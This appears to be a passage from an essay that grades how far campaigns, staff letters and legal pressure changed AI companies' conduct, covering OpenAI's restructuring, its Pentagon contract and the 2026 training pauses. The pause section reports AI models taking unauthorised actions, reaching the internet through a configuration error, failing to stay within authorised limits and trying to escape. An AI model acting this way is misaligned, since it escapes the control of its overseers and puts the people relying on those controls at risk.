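Elon Musk lost in court, but he still contributed to the change in OpenAI's plan. His $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets was more than three times the value of the stake the nonprofit was reportedly due to receive, and an official who let it give up control for so much less would have had to explain why. The bid helped critics who wanted a higher price more than those who wanted the nonprofit to keep control. OpenAI needed an agreement quickly because of its investors, but they had wanted the original plan, so their influence doesn't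 explain why it changed.

The campaigners have a better claim to credit for some of the detailed terms that OpenAI accepted in October. Two of these terms are weaker versions of requests that *Not for Private Gain* made on 12 May, about the priority of the mission and the power to dismiss directors. According to *Not for Private Gain*, a lawyer in the Delaware attorney general's office called the company's adoption of OpenAI's charter "one of the key concessions that we got". The campaigners had relied on the charter in April, but state lawyers could easily have thought of using it themselves.

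Not For Private Gain credited the attorneys general with all 20 concessions. Campaign groups have an incentive to exaggerate their own role, so this is fairly strong evidence that the officials were mainly responsible for the concessions. Drafts of the agreements from before and after 12 May would provide more evidence, but they don't appear to be public.

The change was large compared with the December 2024 plan. It has lasted for a year, with three potential breaches. Some of it would likely have happened without the petitions, so their contribution was probably medium.

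### OpenAI's amended Pentagon contract

Users, employees and lawyers all attacked the contract in the same few days, and OpenAI changed it within days. The timing is therefore almost useless for working out which group's pressure led to the change.

The wording of the amendment is more helpful in showing who influenced it. OpenAI extended the surveillance limits to personal data that agencies buy but left the weapons clause alone, although QuitGPT had also objected to autonomous weapons. Legal experts were concerned about purchased data, which a boycott slogan would be unlikely to mention. Legal critics therefore probably influenced the content of the amendment, and users and staff the decision to make one.

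Google's contract came about two months after OpenAI's, with terms that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence told Nolan were "strictly weaker". Hundreds of Google employees signed a letter, but there was no comparable boycott, and Google does not appear to have reopened the contract. This suggests that pressure from OpenAI's users mattered. But Google's staff revolt was also much smaller relative to its workforce, and by May so many companies had accepted similar terms that Google no longer stood out. A Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that Google was hoping people had moved on after the uproar over OpenAI.

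The Pentagon also had to agree to the new wording, but it could do so without giving up anything it admitted to wanting.

The change to OpenAI's contract was a small to medium concession, since the company kept the contract. It would have been unlikely without the public and internal backlash, because companies rarely renegotiate a contract days after signing it. The new wording still appears to be in force. The backlash as a whole deserves high credit for the change, and the boycott alone probably deserves medium credit.

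### Google's late safety report

Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro before PauseAI's demonstration, so the remaining explanations for the timing are press criticism in early April 2025 and routine delay.

If Google was just slow, its other reports from that period should have been similarly late, and reporters' questions should have made little difference to when they appeared. If the criticism worked, Google should have published later reports faster. Comparing release dates with report dates before and after April 2025 would help show which explanation fits better.

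The protest and the letter deserve credit for DeepMind's admission that government testers had not seen the model before its release, because DeepMind would otherwise have had little reason to admit it. The admission did not change how Google tests or releases models. The campaign contributed little to the report itself.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed some of their work several times in the second half of 2026, which came closer to what safety campaigners want than anything the companies had done before.

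- Late July: Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stops running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restores some of this work fairly quickly, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).
- 28 July: Staff at the leading developers publish *Pacing the Frontier*.
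- 7 August: OpenAI says that its unreleased Astra model may have critical cyberattack capabilities. It pauses any Astra work that doesn't meet stricter controls.
- 14 August: Anthropic says that a pause won't be necessary if it follows the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).
- 18 August: OpenAI reveals a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for models it intends to release. Its largest planned run stays on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.
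- 31 August: Anthropic discloses that it has paused some training after Claude took unauthorised actions (Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).
- 20 September: A research model at OpenAI uses a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models.
- 28 September: Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that OpenAI has dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests.
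- 1 October: OpenAI resumes training, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.
- 30 November: Anthropic says it has moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

OpenAI's pauses have ended. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*, it has also released GPT-6.2 Astra to paying users, so it skipped a version but kept improving its flagship model. Anthropic's August pause was meant to last several weeks and is presumably over, but its later delay is still in effect.

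Security incidents are the best explanation for OpenAI's pauses. The company's first halt came before the staff letter. In its August announcement, OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra, both of which were embarrassing, and did not mention letters or campaigns. OpenAI did not tell reporters when the two-week pause began, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. If the pause had finished by 18 August, it must have started by 4 August, the day a group of attorneys general wrote to the company. That is too close to both letters for the dates to show whether either one prompted the pause. Fortune (2026) reports that the wave of incidents also prompted *Pacing the Frontier*, so that letter and the pauses may have had the same cause.

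Anthropic's chief executive signed the staff letter, but 17 days later the company still said it didn't need to pause. It announced a pause only after finding that its model had misbehaved.

Staff may have had more influence than the letter suggests. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that without a pause, more researchers would have left OpenAI. The company had already lost senior people, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. In September, as alarm spread among employees at the leading developers, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow down further, possibly together with its rivals, according to The Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. Fear of resignations could have made the pauses longer or more public, but no published document shows that it did.

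Legal pressure is a weaker explanation. Florida filed its motion eight days after the September pause began, so the motion can't have caused it. OpenAI then cited the pause in arguing against the court order. It resumed training without waiting for the Florida judge, after fixing flaws that its own agents had found while trying to escape. METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, said on 22 October that they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for other weaknesses they had found earlier in the year. A company that had paused mainly to satisfy critics would probably have sought their approval before restarting.

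OpenAI's new monitoring may be a more durable change than the pauses. The company estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the Hugging Face attack had already used computing worth $4 million to $15 million. The pauses were a medium-sized change, but they were short and would likely have happened without any campaign, so campaigners probably contributed little to them.

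Anthropic's delay is harder to grade. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei said no security incident had prompted it and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard before it began. Amodei also considered a six-week delay substantial, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But he had spent months publicly calling for a slowdown, and his employees were among those pressing for one. Outsiders can't tell how much of the decision came from his own views, his staff or the public mood, so the contribution of pressure is unknown.

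### Sixteen campaigns compared

In the table, "high" means the change would probably not have happened without the campaign. "Medium" means the campaign, along with other causes, probably made the change more likely, faster or stronger. "Low" means the campaign won nothing or its target would probably have acted anyway.

| Target and ask | Lever | Outcome | Likely contribution | Status in early December 2026 |
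|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: drop Project Maven | Staff letter, resignations | Contract not renewed | High | Weapons pledge dropped; classified Pentagon deal signed |
| Google and Amazon: end Project Nimbus | Sit-ins, staff protests | Google fired about 50 people | Low | Contract continues |
| OpenAI: release former staff from exit agreements | Refusals to sign, leaks to reporters | Most former staff released | High | No sign of reversal |
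| Cognition: publish a safety policy | Petition, emails, calls | No reply | Low | Not on METR's latest list |
| Seoul signatories: publish safety frameworks | Public grades | Four that missed the deadline still had none in December 2025 | Low | Zhipu and Mistral still had none in July 2026 |
| OpenAI: keep charity in control or pay it fully | Petitions to attorneys general | Nonprofit kept some control and a 26% stake | Medium | In force, with disputes over compliance |
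| Google DeepMind: honour safety promises | Protest, parliamentarians' letter | Admission about government testing | Low | No public timeline for reports |
| OpenAI: bring back GPT-4o | Complaints from users | Restored within a week | High | Removed in February 2026 |
| Microsoft: end Israeli military contracts | Staff protests, leaks to reporters | Some services to one unit cut off | Medium | Other Israeli contracts continue |
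| Apple and Google: remove X and Grok from app stores | Open letters | Apps stayed; X limited Grok | Low | Chatbot still altered photos in February tests |
| OpenAI: refuse surveillance and autonomous weapons | Boycott, staff dissent, legal criticism | Surveillance wording tightened | Medium | Pentagon contract continues |
| Google: refuse classified military work | Staff petitions, appeal to chief scientist | Deal signed | Low | In force; unions seeking a ballot |
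| OpenAI's president: stop political donations | Staff objections | Planned $25 million gift withdrawn | High | Altman has since criticised such spending |
| Alphabet and Meta: report on AI risks | Shareholder proposals | None passed | Low | SEC plans to scrap the federal rule |
| US government: prepare to pace AI | Letter from developers' staff | Hotline with China | Unknown | No way to control the pace |
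| Five developers: stop developing new models | Nonprofits' lawsuit | No ruling | Unknown | Before the court |

The grades are judgements. Someone who thinks the attorneys general would have demanded the same terms without the campaign could reasonably grade the OpenAI restructuring as low.

The table also has biases that more careful grading can't remove. Campaign groups tend to claim victories because donors and volunteers want to see results, while companies have reasons to deny that pressure worked. Reporters write about large companies and dramatic protests, so a small campaign that failed quietly is unlikely to appear in the table. The record of Cognition's silence exists largely because The Midas Project published it.

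Campaigns can also deter companies from proposing projects. After the Maven protest, Google publicly dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract, but outsiders couldn't tell if managers also decided not to propose smaller military projects because they expected another revolt. The table can't include such projects, so it probably understates the effect of campaigns that made companies cautious.

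Campaigners could make their records more reliable by writing down, before a campaign starts, how likely they think the company is to make the change without them. They could then compare these forecasts with results, including at companies they decided not to target. AI campaign groups don't appear to have published such forecasts.
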